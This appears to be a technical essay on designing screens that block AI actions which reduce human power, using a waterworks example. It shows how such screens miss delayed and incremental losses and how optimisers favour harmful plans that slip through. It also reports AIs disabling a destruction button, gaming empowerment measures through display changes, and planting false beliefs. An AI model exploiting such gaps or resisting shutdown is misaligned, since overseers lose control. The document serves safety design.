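# Screening AI Actions for Delayed and Gradual Loss of Human Power

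## What a screen on human power does, and two kinds of loss it can miss

An AI system can do the job people gave it and still leave them with less control over their own affairs. One family of safety proposals tries to prevent this with a screen, a rule that removes every action that would reduce human power by more than a set amount. The AI then takes the best of the remaining actions. Human power means how wide a range of outcomes people can reliably bring about if they choose to.

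Robotics has used similar filters for years. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes some that simulate a machine's next moves before allowing a command, and others that slow the machine as it nears the edge of a region known to be safe. A robot's filter mostly has to cover the next few seconds, but people can lose power over years. Because a screen on human power checks only a limited stretch of the future, it can pass an action that causes a delayed loss, meaning a loss of human power that begins only some time after the action. The screen also has to allow small losses, because almost anything a useful system does changes somebody's options a little. It can therefore miss an incremental loss, which is a large loss made up of steps that are each small enough to pass.

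### The rule in two stages

Call the set of available actions $A$. The first stage keeps a smaller set $K$, and the second stage picks one action, $a^*$, from it:

$$K=\{a\in A:\ \hat P_k(a)\ \ge\ B-\tau\ \text{ for every } k=1,\dots,H\}$$

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in K}\,V(a)$$

Here $a$ is a single action, and $\hat P_k(a)$ is a forecasting model's estimate of human power $k$ steps after the AI takes that action. The hat marks it as an estimate. $B$ is the baseline the screen compares the estimate with. $\tau$ (tau) is the tolerance, the largest loss the screen lets a single action cause, and $H$ is the lookahead horizon, the number of future steps the screen checks. $V(a)$ is the task value, which measures how well the action serves the job and leaves out its effect on power. "Arg max" means the action with the highest task value.

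Power is measured in bits. Each bit doubles the number of outcomes people can reliably choose between, so 1,024 outcomes make 10 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses the same convention for its own measure.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) presents the most similar published rule. Its algorithm maximises task reward subject to three conditions: people request a shutdown whenever they need one, the AI always obeys, and shutting it down does not, on average, leave people below a neutral level of welfare. Without the last condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making people too dependent on it to switch it off. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that two of the conditions refer to what people truly value, and that a designer who could specify this could simply tell the AI to maximise it. A screen on power avoids this problem because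 it depends on what people could bring about, whatever they happen to want.

A filter-then-optimise rule is completely safe if its filter is perfect. Oh and colleagues start from the largest set of states within which some choice of actions can keep the system clear of failure forever. Their perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of that set. They prove that an AI learning behind this filter never causes a failure, and that the best behaviour it can learn is as good at the task as the best safe behaviour. The proof depends on the filter having an unlimited horizon. A screen with a horizon of 12 steps can pass an action that leads, at step 13, to a state where failure is unavoidable. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a paper on filters that run while a robot is moving, explains why designers settle for a limited horizon: without strong assumptions about the future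 environment, nobody can generally certify safety over an unlimited one.

### Two other ways to protect human power

Instead of using a screen, a designer could have the AI maximise $V(a)$ minus a penalty, equal to some weight times the human power lost. Attainable utility preservation, introduced in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is a method of this kind, though it penalises changes in what the AI itself could achieve. A penalty allows any loss of power if the gain on the task is big enough, whereas a screen rules out losses beyond the tolerance regardless of the gain. But the screen ignores losses within the tolerance, which a penalty would still count against an action.

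The weight is also hard to set. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated planner a goal it could reach only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden disc. Avoiding the disc was meant to take priority over staying in the lane. With the same penalty weight for both rules, the planner crossed the disc in all 20 runs at every weight they tried from 0.05 to 2. At a weight of 5, it mostly stalled and reached the goal twice. Filtering candidate plans in order of priority kept the planner out of the disc in all 20 runs. So did separate weights for the two rules in a ratio of 25 to 1, once the researchers had tuned them. But when the filter ranked both rules ahead of progress, the planner followed both and never reached the goal.

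That drawback raises the question of whether human power should have strict priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks access to the off switch and low impact above usefulness in a fixed order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) cautions that such orderings suit only goals that nobody would trade against each other, which may be uncommon. People trade a little control for convenience every day, and the screen's tolerance allows for that.

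The other alternative is to make human power the AI's goal. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed human empowerment, a measure from information theory, as a guide for robots. Heitzig and Potham also built their measure mainly for an AI to increase. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about how people behave, an assistant with this objective guarantees them a minimum average level of success across the goals they might have. Unlike a screened AI, an AI with this goal has a reason to restore lost power. But it also searches for whatever scores as empowering, and Heitzig and Potham warn that full maximisation could favour actions that only seem empowering.

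### A waterworks with 10 bits of power

To illustrate both kinds of loss, suppose a town's staff run a waterworks with an AI's help. Together, the staff can reliably bring about 1,024 different outcomes, or 10 bits of power, by choosing which districts get water, at what pressure, from which source and with what treatment. Each step is one month, and the horizon is 12 months. The tolerance is 0.15 bit per action, which allows about a tenth of those outcomes to disappear. The baseline is the staff's power at the moment of each decision. The forecast for an action assumes that the AI takes it and makes no further changes.

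In Case A, the AI proposes to let operator training lapse. Human power stays the same for 24 months because the trained operators are still there. Then the last of them leave or lose their skills, and power falls to 4 bits, or 16 outcomes. Rebuilding the skills takes 18 months.

In Case B the AI proposes to automate one more procedure each month. Each step removes 0.1 bit, or roughly 7% of the outcomes then within the staff's reach. After 60 months the staff have lost 6 bits and have 4 left.

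| | Case A: training lapses | Case B: monthly automation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the screen checks | 1 | 60 |
| Largest forecast loss within 12 months, per decision | 0 bits | 0.1 bit |
| Tolerance | 0.15 bit | 0.15 bit |
| Result | Passes | Passes every time |
| Power in the end | 4 bits, after 24 months | 4 bits, after 60 months |

Both cases end with the staff able to choose among one sixty-fourth of the outcomes they started with, and the screen has worked exactly as specified. No estimate was wrong. In Case A the damage lies beyond month 12. In Case B the trouble is that each decision gets a fresh baseline. Had the town submitted a year of automation as a single plan, the forecast loss would have been 1.2 bits, eight times the tolerance, and the plan would have failed. Split into monthly decisions, it passes. (Writers on AI and society discuss a much larger version of Case B under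 the name gradual disempowerment.)

In Case A, the coming drop enters the forecast about a year after the lapse. Retraining takes 18 months and the drop is 12 months off, so every available action now leads to a breach, even retraining at once. The set $K$ is empty and the formula has no answer. Heitzig and Potham note that their measure could serve as a constraint, requiring that power never fall or that it stay above its starting level, but that the resulting problem may have no solution. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for complex robots, identifies the same gap in the standard robotic filter, which picks the permitted action nearest to the one proposed and does not define a least harmful action when none is permitted. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues fill this gap by falling back on the candidates that least violate the rule that blocked everything. For the waterworks, that would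 mean starting the retraining late, which is better than not starting it. A designer has to write such a fallback in beforehand.

### Why the winning plan is likelier to be a miss

Every screen lets some harmful plans through. Even if these plans are rare, the AI may pick them often, because the second stage of the rule does not pick at random.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI considers 1,000 plans for the waterworks, of which 900 are harmless and 100 would leave the staff with much less power. The screen removes 90 of the harmful plans. A random pick from the remaining 910 has a 1.1% chance of being harmful. If harmful and harmless plans do equally well on the task, the top scorer has the same 1.1% chance. Now suppose that scores on the task follow a bell curve and that harmful plans score one standard deviation higher on average. The chance that the top scorer is harmful rises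 to about 16%. If the AI searches ten times as many plans, in the same proportions and with an equally good screen, the chance rises to about 26%.

All of this depends on harmful plans scoring well. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a mathematical treatment of what happens when someone optimises an imperfect measure, likewise finds that much depends on how the measure's error relates to the true goal. At the waterworks, there is good reason to expect harmful plans to score well. Training costs money and takes operators off shift, so dropping it looks efficient, and automating a procedure saves labour this month. Both savings come from removing something that keeps the staff capable. The first stage would already have rejected a plan that made its gains through visible harm, such as firing half the operators tomorrow. The plans left at the top of the ranking therefore disproportionately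 cause harm that arrives late or in small pieces, even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the same pattern through a series of patches. Programmers ask an AI to make people happy, then find it planning to administer heroin. They forbid heroin, and the next-best plan is cocaine. They forbid a list of drugs, and the AI starts looking into a new drug that isn't on the list. The entry predicts this pattern wherever a system searches for anything that achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe every bad plan similar to a forbidden one, and the system lacks a complete account of what people value. One reply beneath the entry objects that nobody sensible would build a system out of ad hoc prohibitions, because the approach looks doomed from the start. A screen on power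 is a better design than a list of banned drugs, because one general criterion covers plans nobody thought of. But a plan can still fall just outside the screen's limits, which for the waterworks screen are exactly 12 months and 0.15 bit.

There is recent evidence from language models that a fixed checker grows less trustworthy as good candidates grow scarcer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies models that keep attempting a mathematics problem until an imperfect checker accepts an answer. If a share $\alpha$ of attempts is correct and the checker wrongly accepts a share $\epsilon$ of the incorrect ones, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is

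$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 5% and half of all attempts are correct, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 83% when only one attempt in a hundred is correct. Human experts and AI judges re-marked accepted answers and found the same pattern, with accepted answers wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. The same arithmetic applies to the waterworks if most of the really lucrative plans make their money by running down the staff.

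Errors in the forecast add to the problem, and their effects differ. In a second simulation, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues gave their filter a perfect forecast, and the planner reached its goal without a violation. Random noise in the measured distance to the forbidden regions made the planner so cautious that it never reached the goal. An error in the predicted speed of movement was worse, because the planner reached the goal and looked safe by its own forecast but broke its constraints in 3 of 5 runs. A screen on human power also depends on predicting when things will happen, but over months and with people involved. One partial remedy is to confine the search to options close to those in the data, so that the optimiser cannot exploit regions where the model is unreliable. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) does this for constraints learned from data. The remedy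 would not help in Case A or Case B, where the forecasts were right.

### The designer's choices, in order

The designer must first define the measure of power and the period it covers, because a tolerance of 0.15 bit is meaningless until it is clear what a bit measures. The next decisions are how far ahead the screen should look, since 12 months was too short for Case A, and whether and by how much to discount distant losses relative to those next month. The designer should then consider the AI's own planning range, because an AI that plans further ahead than the screen checks can find gains while the resulting losses of power fall outside the check. Case B requires separate decisions about which baseline to use and whether to cap the total loss as well as the loss from each action. The last steps are to test the screen before it goes into service and measure the staff's actual power afterwards.

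## Choosing a measure of human power and the time it covers

The screen uses two lengths of time that are easy to confuse, the lookahead horizon $H$ and the acting span $n$. The acting span is how much time people would have available to act at each moment the screen checks. Staff who can do little in an hour may be able to do a great deal in a year. With a horizon of 12 months and an acting span of one month, the waterworks screen makes 12 checks, each covering what the staff could bring about in one month.

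In Case A, the measured loss of power depends on $n$. Once the trained operators have gone, staff with one month to act have 4 bits of power. With 24 months they have all 10, because they could spend 18 months retraining and then choose. A 24-month measure therefore shows no loss from the collapse in training. A town with a burst main can't wait for staff to retrain, so the figures of 10 and 4 bits in Case A both use one month.

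### Empowerment as channel capacity

The best-known measure, empowerment, comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It treats a person's actions as messages sent into the world and the person's later observations as messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information that could get through:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s)$$

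Here $s$ is the present state of the world, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the person's next $n$ actions, and $S_n$ is what the person observes after the last of them. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions, so the result describes what the person could do rather than what they do. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that most work fixes the whole sequence in advance, although letting the person react along the way can raise the value.

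If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can reach and tell apart. Suppose an operator looks after two closed valves and each month can switch one of them or do nothing. After one month there are three possible arrangements, or 1.58 bits. Two months allow nine sequences of actions but only four arrangements, so the operator has 2 bits, and a longer span adds nothing. Unreliable equipment lowers the figure. A switch with two settings gives 1 bit if it always works, but 0.53 bit if it produces the wrong setting a tenth of the time.

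The measure also depends on what the operator can see. Without a gauge on the second valve, the operator can distinguish only two results, and empowerment falls to 1 bit. That seems fair, because control is hard to use when nobody can observe its effects. If the control panel also displays every past command, however, all nine sequences become distinguishable, and two-month empowerment rises to 3.17 bits. Over 12 months it reaches 19 bits, although the operator still controls only two valves. Salge and colleagues point out more generally that an agent able to sense all its past actions has the same empowerment everywhere. An AI that could redesign the control panel could therefore offset a real loss of power in the measure by displaying old commands, unless the designer fixes beforehand which observations count.

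### A robot that guards human options

Salge and Polani proposed using human empowerment to guide robots. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path, and the robot can safely block the beam with its body. They calculated the person's empowerment for each position the robot might take. It was highest where the robot stood in the beam and let the person through, and low where the robot stood close enough to get in the person's way. They hadn't given the robot any rule that lasers are harmful or that people want to get past them.

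The benefit appeared only when the person was near the beam. From farther away, the person couldn't have reached the beam within the acting span, so blocking it didn't affect the calculation. A screen using this measure would let the robot stop blocking the beam while the person was still far away, even if the person was heading toward it.

Salge and Polani call the time horizon, by which they mean the acting span, the "central free parameter" of the calculation and a critical limitation. A robot with a short span might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would need a far longer one to recognise restrictions that bring benefits later. Their example is environmental law, which limits what people may do now to prevent lasting damage. A short-span screen would count such a law as a loss of power and could remove an action that helped to enforce it. In principle the formula works for any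 span, but the number of action sequences multiplies with every step. With five possible actions at each step, 12 steps allow about 244 million sequences.

### How the span misleads

Salge and colleagues point out that with a span of one step, an agent locked in a tiny room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. For example, an agent on a square grid that can move in four directions or stay put can reach five squares in one step, whether it starts in the middle of a three-by-three room or in an open field.

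| Acting span | Open field | Locked room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 5 squares, 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 13 squares, 3.70 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |
| 10 steps | 221 squares, 7.79 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |

An action that locked the door would cost nothing on the one-step measure and 4.6 bits on the ten-step measure.

Very long spans create a different problem, because they register only the losses that people couldn't undo before the span ended. In a ten-by-ten maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst positions (about 11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits in the best (about 46). With 100 steps, every position scores 6.64 bits, because the agent has time to walk out of any dead end and reach any square. Similarly, the 24-month figure missed the loss of training at the waterworks because people could undo that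 loss within 24 months.

Empowerment calculated over a moderate span can carry some information about the world beyond that span. In the maze, five-step empowerment tended to be higher in squares with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. But this depends on the world being fairly uniform. In a version with a box the agent could push, the relationship no longer held where the box was beyond the agent's span.

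A designer cannot always avoid choosing $n$ by letting it grow until empowerment settles on a value. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give a case where empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it never approaches a limit. For example, staff might be able to switch a treatment plant from its standard mode into either of two others, but have to return it to standard mode the following month. Starting in standard mode, the plant could be in either of two modes after an odd number of months, so the staff's empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it can only be in standard mode, so their empowerment is 0 bits.

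The other counterexample concerns the choices made before the endpoint. Suppose the staff in each of two towns choose between two water sources in the first month and two treatments in the second. In one town the source dictates the treatment, while in the other the staff choose each freely. If the final observation shows only the treatment, both towns have 1 bit of empowerment at one month and 1 bit at two, although the freer town has four possible courses of events and the other has only two. Empowerment in its usual form counts endpoints, so an AI could make one decision dictate another without lowering measured empowerment.

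Turner and colleagues prefer to average over goals. To compute their measure, POWER, they draw many possible reward functions at random, find the best long-run reward an agent could get under each, leave out the reward for the starting state, and average the results. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and one that can settle in either of two states has 2/3. POWER converges as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. It also depends on which rewards the designer includes, so the dead end has the highest POWER if the only reward is for reaching it.

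Turner and colleagues also raise a problem that is more serious for the waterworks. A measure that assumes perfect choices implies that anybody has the power to win next week's lottery, because some choice of numbers will win. They propose a variant that counts only strategies the agent knows. Ordinary empowerment has the same defect, because it is maximized over all possible actions, including ones nobody would know to take. In Case A, the pumps and valves still respond to the right commands after the last trained operator leaves. If the lapse destroys only knowledge, empowerment stays at 10 bits, and lengthening the lookahead horizon will not reveal a loss.

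### Combining several spans

If no single span is safe, a designer can combine many. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define discounted empowerment as a weighted sum:

$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\lambda^k\,\mathfrak{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

The discount factor $\lambda$, which is at most 1, gives longer spans smaller weights. $N$ sets the longest span in the sum. Spans long enough to give every state the same value add the same amount to every total, so only the shorter spans affect comparisons between states.

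Schneider and colleagues tested this by training software agents to seek empowerment in a small grid world, then measuring how quickly they learned to reach particular squares. Agents benefited less when the span was very short or too long. At 32 steps, empowerment was nearly uniform across the grid. The best single span depended on the environment, whereas discounted empowerment did well without tuning. The researchers used a $\lambda$ of 0.95 throughout, though the exact value made little difference. These results are encouraging, but the experiment measured how useful empowerment was as preparation for later tasks. A screen with a fixed tolerance needs a measure that meets a stricter standard, because it must capture the size of a loss as well as which state ranks higher.

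Suppose the waterworks screen averages the staff's power over spans of one to 12 months, with weights falling by 5% a month. An action halves what the staff can do within a month but leaves their power over every longer span unchanged. The loss is 1 bit on the one-month span, which carries about 11% of the total weight, so the average falls by 0.11 bit. This is within the tolerance of 0.15 bit, so the action passes. If the screen used the weighted sum instead of the average, that loss would count as a full bit, but a loss of 0.02 bit at every span would also fail, because it would add up to 0.18 bit. The designer would therefore have to choose a new tolerance for the sum.

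Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity in simulated machines in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*. Their controller plans a short way ahead, acts to keep empowerment high, and then plans again. It could right a fallen hopping robot and, with some planning methods, swing a pendulum upright with no other goal. But results depended heavily on the planning horizon, and lengthening it did not steadily improve them. They describe the choice of horizon as an open problem for empowerment-based control in general. Part of the problem may come from the search for good plans, which a screen that only measures power would avoid. Their method also relies on a straight-line approximation of how the machine moves. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a longer span is automatically safer.

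Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, also consider a strict cut-off a problem. In their method, soft-horizon empowerment, a game-playing program keeps a limited set of action sequences and prefers those that it roughly predicts are likely to preserve its options beyond the cut-off. They tested it on games modelled on Pac-Man and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

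### Counting the goals people can attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) bases its measure of power on goals instead of observations. A goal is any condition a person might want to be true, such as "the east district has water". The AI needs a model of what a person would do if they had each goal, including their habits, mistakes and gaps in knowledge, but it doesn't need to know which goals people actually have.

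The first step is to work out the person's discounted chance $C_g(s)$ of attaining goal $g$ from state $s$:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ already holds in } s\\[2pt] \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the process ends before the goal is met, $C_g$ is 0. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the states $s'$ that might come next, given how the person would pursue the goal and how the AI and everyone else would behave. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. A goal the person is certain to reach in one month is worth $\gamma$ now, and one that takes two months is worth $\gamma^2$.

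The second step combines the goals into one person's power at one moment:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta=2$, so that control over outcomes counts for more than gambling on them. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes gets $1^2+1^2=2$, or 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with a different pair of outcomes on each coin, has a one-in-two chance at each of four goals. With an exponent of 1, these chances would also add up to 2, the same as for the two certain outcomes. With an exponent of 2, they add up to 1, which is 0 bits. The scale is also symmetrical. Being able to choose any of $k$ outcomes for certain gives $\log_2 k$ bits, and leaving the same $k$ outcomes entirely to chance gives minus $\log_2 k$.

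Take three goals at the waterworks, with $\gamma=0.9$ per month.

| Goal | How the staff would attain it | $C_g$ | $C_g^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present supply | It already holds | 1 | 1 |
| Switch to the reserve well | Certain, after two months | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.656 |
| Change the treatment process | 50% chance next month, no second try | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.203 |

The squares add up to 1.859, and the logarithm is 0.89 bit. If all three goals were certain and immediate, the result would be 1.58 bits. Suppose the AI proposes to retire the only operator who properly knows how to run the reserve well, which would cut the chance of a successful switch to 50%. The square for that goal drops to 0.164, which lowers the total to 1.367 and the staff's power to 0.45 bit. The loss of 0.44 bit is nearly three times the tolerance, so the action fails. Empowerment could have failed to show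 this loss, because the well's pump would work exactly as before for anyone who knew how to run it.

In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they want any such measure to satisfy. For example, adding an unattainable goal should change nothing, and delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which of two situations gives a person more power. The logarithm follows from requiring that power over independent systems add up. If the staff have 8 options for the pipes (3 bits) and 128 for the treatment plant (7 bits), and neither affects the other, they have 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. The formula for $C_g$ has a weaker basis, because their conditions leave several possibilities open and they say they picked the simplest.

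Modelling people as they are also changes what counts as helpful. Empowerment always rises when a person gets more options with certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who chooses well from a short menu but makes more mistakes as it grows. At one moderate accuracy setting, this person's power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, it falls to 1.5 bits, although empowerment is 6.6 bits.

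The acting span still has to be chosen, now through $\gamma$. Suppose the residents could build a new reservoir in five years. At $\gamma=0.9$ per month, that goal adds about three millionths to the sum, so an AI could destroy the site without any noticeable loss of measured power. At 0.99 it adds 0.3. But a $\gamma$ close to 1 also counts an ability that is slow to restore almost as much as one people have now. After the training lapse in Case A, the 16 immediate outcomes and the 1,008 that require retraining together give 5.3 bits at $\gamma=0.9$ and 9.5 bits at 0.99. No single value suits both the reservoir and the burst main, so a designer might run the screen once at each value and accept only actions that pass both times.

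### With whose help, and at whose expense

Because $C_g$ includes the AI's own behaviour, a goal that people can attain only by asking the AI counts as attainable. In Case B, if the AI runs an automated procedure whenever the staff request it, automating that procedure does not reduce their power on this measure, and after 60 months they may still have 10 bits. The loss of 0.1 bit a month appears only if the calculation leaves out the AI's help.

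In a toy case analysed by Heitzig and Potham, an AI that maximises a measure of human power that counts the AI's help usually lets a person pause it, unless the person relies on it too heavily. But it tends to disable a button that would destroy it, since destruction would end its help for good. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the AI plan as though it might at some point start acting at random, or even start minimising human power. A screen could more simply calculate human power with the AI switched off, but that alone would miss an AI that obstructed people while it was running. It seems safer to calculate power with the AI on and with it off, and use the lower figure.

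Other gaps are harder to close. Heitzig and Potham warn that designers or training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave, or a convenient set of goals, which would make the estimate of human power too high. They note that an AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this made people's goals easier to attain. An AI might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. The measure would show human power rising but would not include the widening gap between the AI's power and theirs.

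The waterworks' 10 bits measure the power of the staff as a group. If the AI moved every control to one manager's desk, the group could still produce the same 1,024 outcomes, but everyone else in it would have lost their say. The measure also leaves out the residents. The staff's ability to cut off any district counts as power for the staff, but it means that residents could lose their water. Salge and Polani observe that control over a shared part of the world is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. Salge and colleagues report simulations by other researchers in which agents that each pursued their own empowerment sometimes all did well and sometimes gained only at one another's expense.

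Heitzig and Potham address part of this by combining individuals' power so that the weakest count most:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

$I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. With $\xi=1$, two people with 5 bits each have a combined score of 4. If one has 9 bits and the other 1, the total is still 10 bits but the score falls to about 1. If the weaker person then lost their last bit, no gain to the stronger person could make up for it. The formula protects weaker people only if the designer includes them in the sum. Heitzig and Potham say they did not study people's ability to influence one another's power. For the waterworks, the designer should at least calculate residents' power separately from the staff's and apply the tolerance to each group.

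### A formula that rewarded the opposite

Even a formula with a sensible description can reward the wrong thing. One proposed definition of power, which its author has since withdrawn, compared two outcomes, both judged by a person's values. It took how good the outcome is when the person acts on those values and subtracted how good it is when the person acts on different ones. The subtraction was meant to give a powerless person a score of zero.

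Suppose a resident truly prefers either river water or well water, with equal probability, and the AI knows which. Getting the preferred water is worth 1, the other kind is worth 0, and no water is worth −10. The formula's first average uses a request drawn at random and scores the result by the preference that the request expresses. Its second average uses the resident's sincere request and scores the result by a preference drawn at random. An obedient AI gets 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so the formula gives it 0.5.

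Another AI might grant insincere requests and shut off the water in response to sincere ones. Half of the random requests match the resident's true preference and bring −10, while the other half bring 1, for an average of −4.5. Every request in the second average is sincere, so that average is −10. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 5.5, eleven times the obedient AI's score. Yet this AI would leave real residents without water, because they mostly ask for what they want.

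A screen built on this formula would pass the shut-off as a large gain in human power. A designer can find this flaw before building anything by doing a few lines of arithmetic on an extreme case. Dropping the subtraction removes the reward for shutting off the water, but an AI facing an unclear request might still score well by gathering power for itself until somebody clarified the request.

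## Deciding how far ahead the screen must look

Chess programmers met the problem of limited lookahead decades ago. A chess program usually cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it stops after a fixed number of moves and scores the positions it has reached. A loss beyond the last move searched does not affect the score. The program therefore picks moves that delay an unavoidable loss past that point, because they score as if they had prevented it. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, studied these errors and called the pattern the horizon effect.

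### A bishop that White could not save

In one of Berliner's examples, Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop, and White cannot prevent it. The program, playing White, searches three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player). If the bishop retreats, a black pawn advances and traps it within those three half-moves, so the score includes the loss. If White first pushes a pawn in the centre, Black takes it and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three half-moves. Because the move that traps the bishop would be the fourth, the score counts the pawn as lost but the bishop as safe, and the program gives the pawn away.

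On the program's next turn, the bishop is in as much danger as before, and the program can briefly delay losing it again by trading a rook for a less valuable piece. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until they had turned a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

Chess programmers already knew that stopping halfway through an exchange of pieces gave absurd scores, so they had added a quiescence search, which continues from the last position until things settle down. This search usually followed only captures, so it missed the pawn advance that traps the bishop. Another patch extended the program's preferred line by two half-moves, which exposed only threats that take a single move to carry out. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" was not an adequate cure, and that the search should continue until everything the score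 depends on has settled.

Looking further ahead has helped chess programs a great deal. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, an updated magazine article from 1983, describes a position in which programs of that time threw away a won game to delay losing a rook. When Friedel tried to recreate the blunder with a modern program, it won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move. But a chess program knows the game's fixed rules exactly, so it makes no mistake about where the pieces stand after 20 moves, whereas nobody can forecast a town's staffing with that accuracy.

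The waterworks screen can make the same error. Suppose the drop at month 24 has just entered its 12-month forecast, and the town could pay the last trained operators to stay one month longer. With that bonus, the forecast shows 10 bits for the next 12 months, so the screen passes the action. A month later the drop is within the forecast again, and the screen passes another bonus. This could go on for years, at growing expense, without anyone starting to retrain.

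Other parts of the comparison fit less well. The chess program faces a loss it cannot prevent. In Case A, the lapse in training causes the loss, so a screen could prevent the loss by blocking the lapse. Berliner also found that programs rushed to take an advantage that would have been larger if they had waited, because they counted only gains within the horizon. A screen gives no credit for gains, so it would not encourage this, but a temporary gain can still hide a loss. If the AI replaced half the permanent operators with contractors on 13-month contracts, a 12-month forecast would show no change.

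### Warning in time, or refusal at the outset

In Case A, training lapses at month 0, power falls from 10 bits to 4 at month 24, and retraining takes 18 months. The screen's horizon determines when the loss first appears in the forecast, and so how much time people have left to respond.

| Horizon | Loss enters the forecast | Retraining begun then would end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 30 | Six months at 4 bits |
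| 18 months | Month 6 | Month 24 | No loss, if retraining starts at once |
| 24 months | Month 0 | Not needed | The screen refuses the lapse |

More generally, let $D$ be the delay between an action and the loss it causes, and $R$ the recovery time, meaning how long people need to prevent or repair the loss once they know it is coming. With a horizon of $H$, the loss enters the forecast $D-H$ months after the action, which leaves $H$ months before it happens. Then:

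$$\text{warning in time requires } H\ge R,\qquad \text{refusal at the outset requires } H\ge D.$$

A designer who cannot predict every delay can start by setting the horizon to the longest recovery time. With an 18-month horizon, for example, the screen blocks any action whose damage would arrive within 18 months and gives at least 18 months' warning of later damage. This assumes that the forecast is right and that somebody acts on it.

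The second assumption is easy to overlook, because a screen only removes actions. Suppose the screen treats doing nothing as an action, and retraining is one of the AI's options. At month 6 of Case A, doing nothing fails and retraining passes, so the AI has to choose retraining. But many designs always allow the AI to do nothing, and an AI that runs pumps may have no authority to hire instructors. The warning is then useless unless a particular person has a duty to respond to it, and each month of delay adds another month at 4 bits.

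Recovery time includes everything that has to happen before the repair is complete. If the council needs three months to approve the money for retraining, the recovery time is 21 months. Recovery time can also change. If the AI reassigned the only instructors to other work, the staff would still have 10 bits of power, but retraining might take 30 months, and an 18-month horizon would be too short. The screen should therefore forecast both power and recovery time, and treat a large increase in recovery time as a loss.

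Some losses cannot be repaired. If heavy pumping eventually draws seawater into the town's wells, a warning may come when the damage is already certain. Only refusing the pumping at the start would prevent the loss. That requires a horizon as long as the delay, which has no obvious limit.

### Safe end states

Control theorists, who study how to steer machines and other changing systems, can get a lasting guarantee from a short forecast by restricting the states in which it may end. A driver who can always stop within the stretch of road lit by the headlights, and can safely stay parked there, doesn't need to know what lies beyond it.

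The perfect filter that Oh and colleagues analysed relies on the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe forever. This set is usually too hard to calculate for a complicated system, but a much smaller set is enough if the designer knows how to keep the system inside it. Control theorists call such a set a terminal set when every plan has to end in it.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use a terminal set in what they call a predictive safety filter. The filter works as follows at each step:

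1. A learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a backup plan of $N$ steps that stays within the limits throughout and ends in the terminal set. The plan's first action should be as close as possible to the proposed one.
3. If the plan can begin with the proposed action, the system takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the plan's modified first action.
4. If the filter finds no plan, the system follows the remainder of the last valid one. When it reaches the terminal set, a controller designed for that set takes over and keeps it within the limits.

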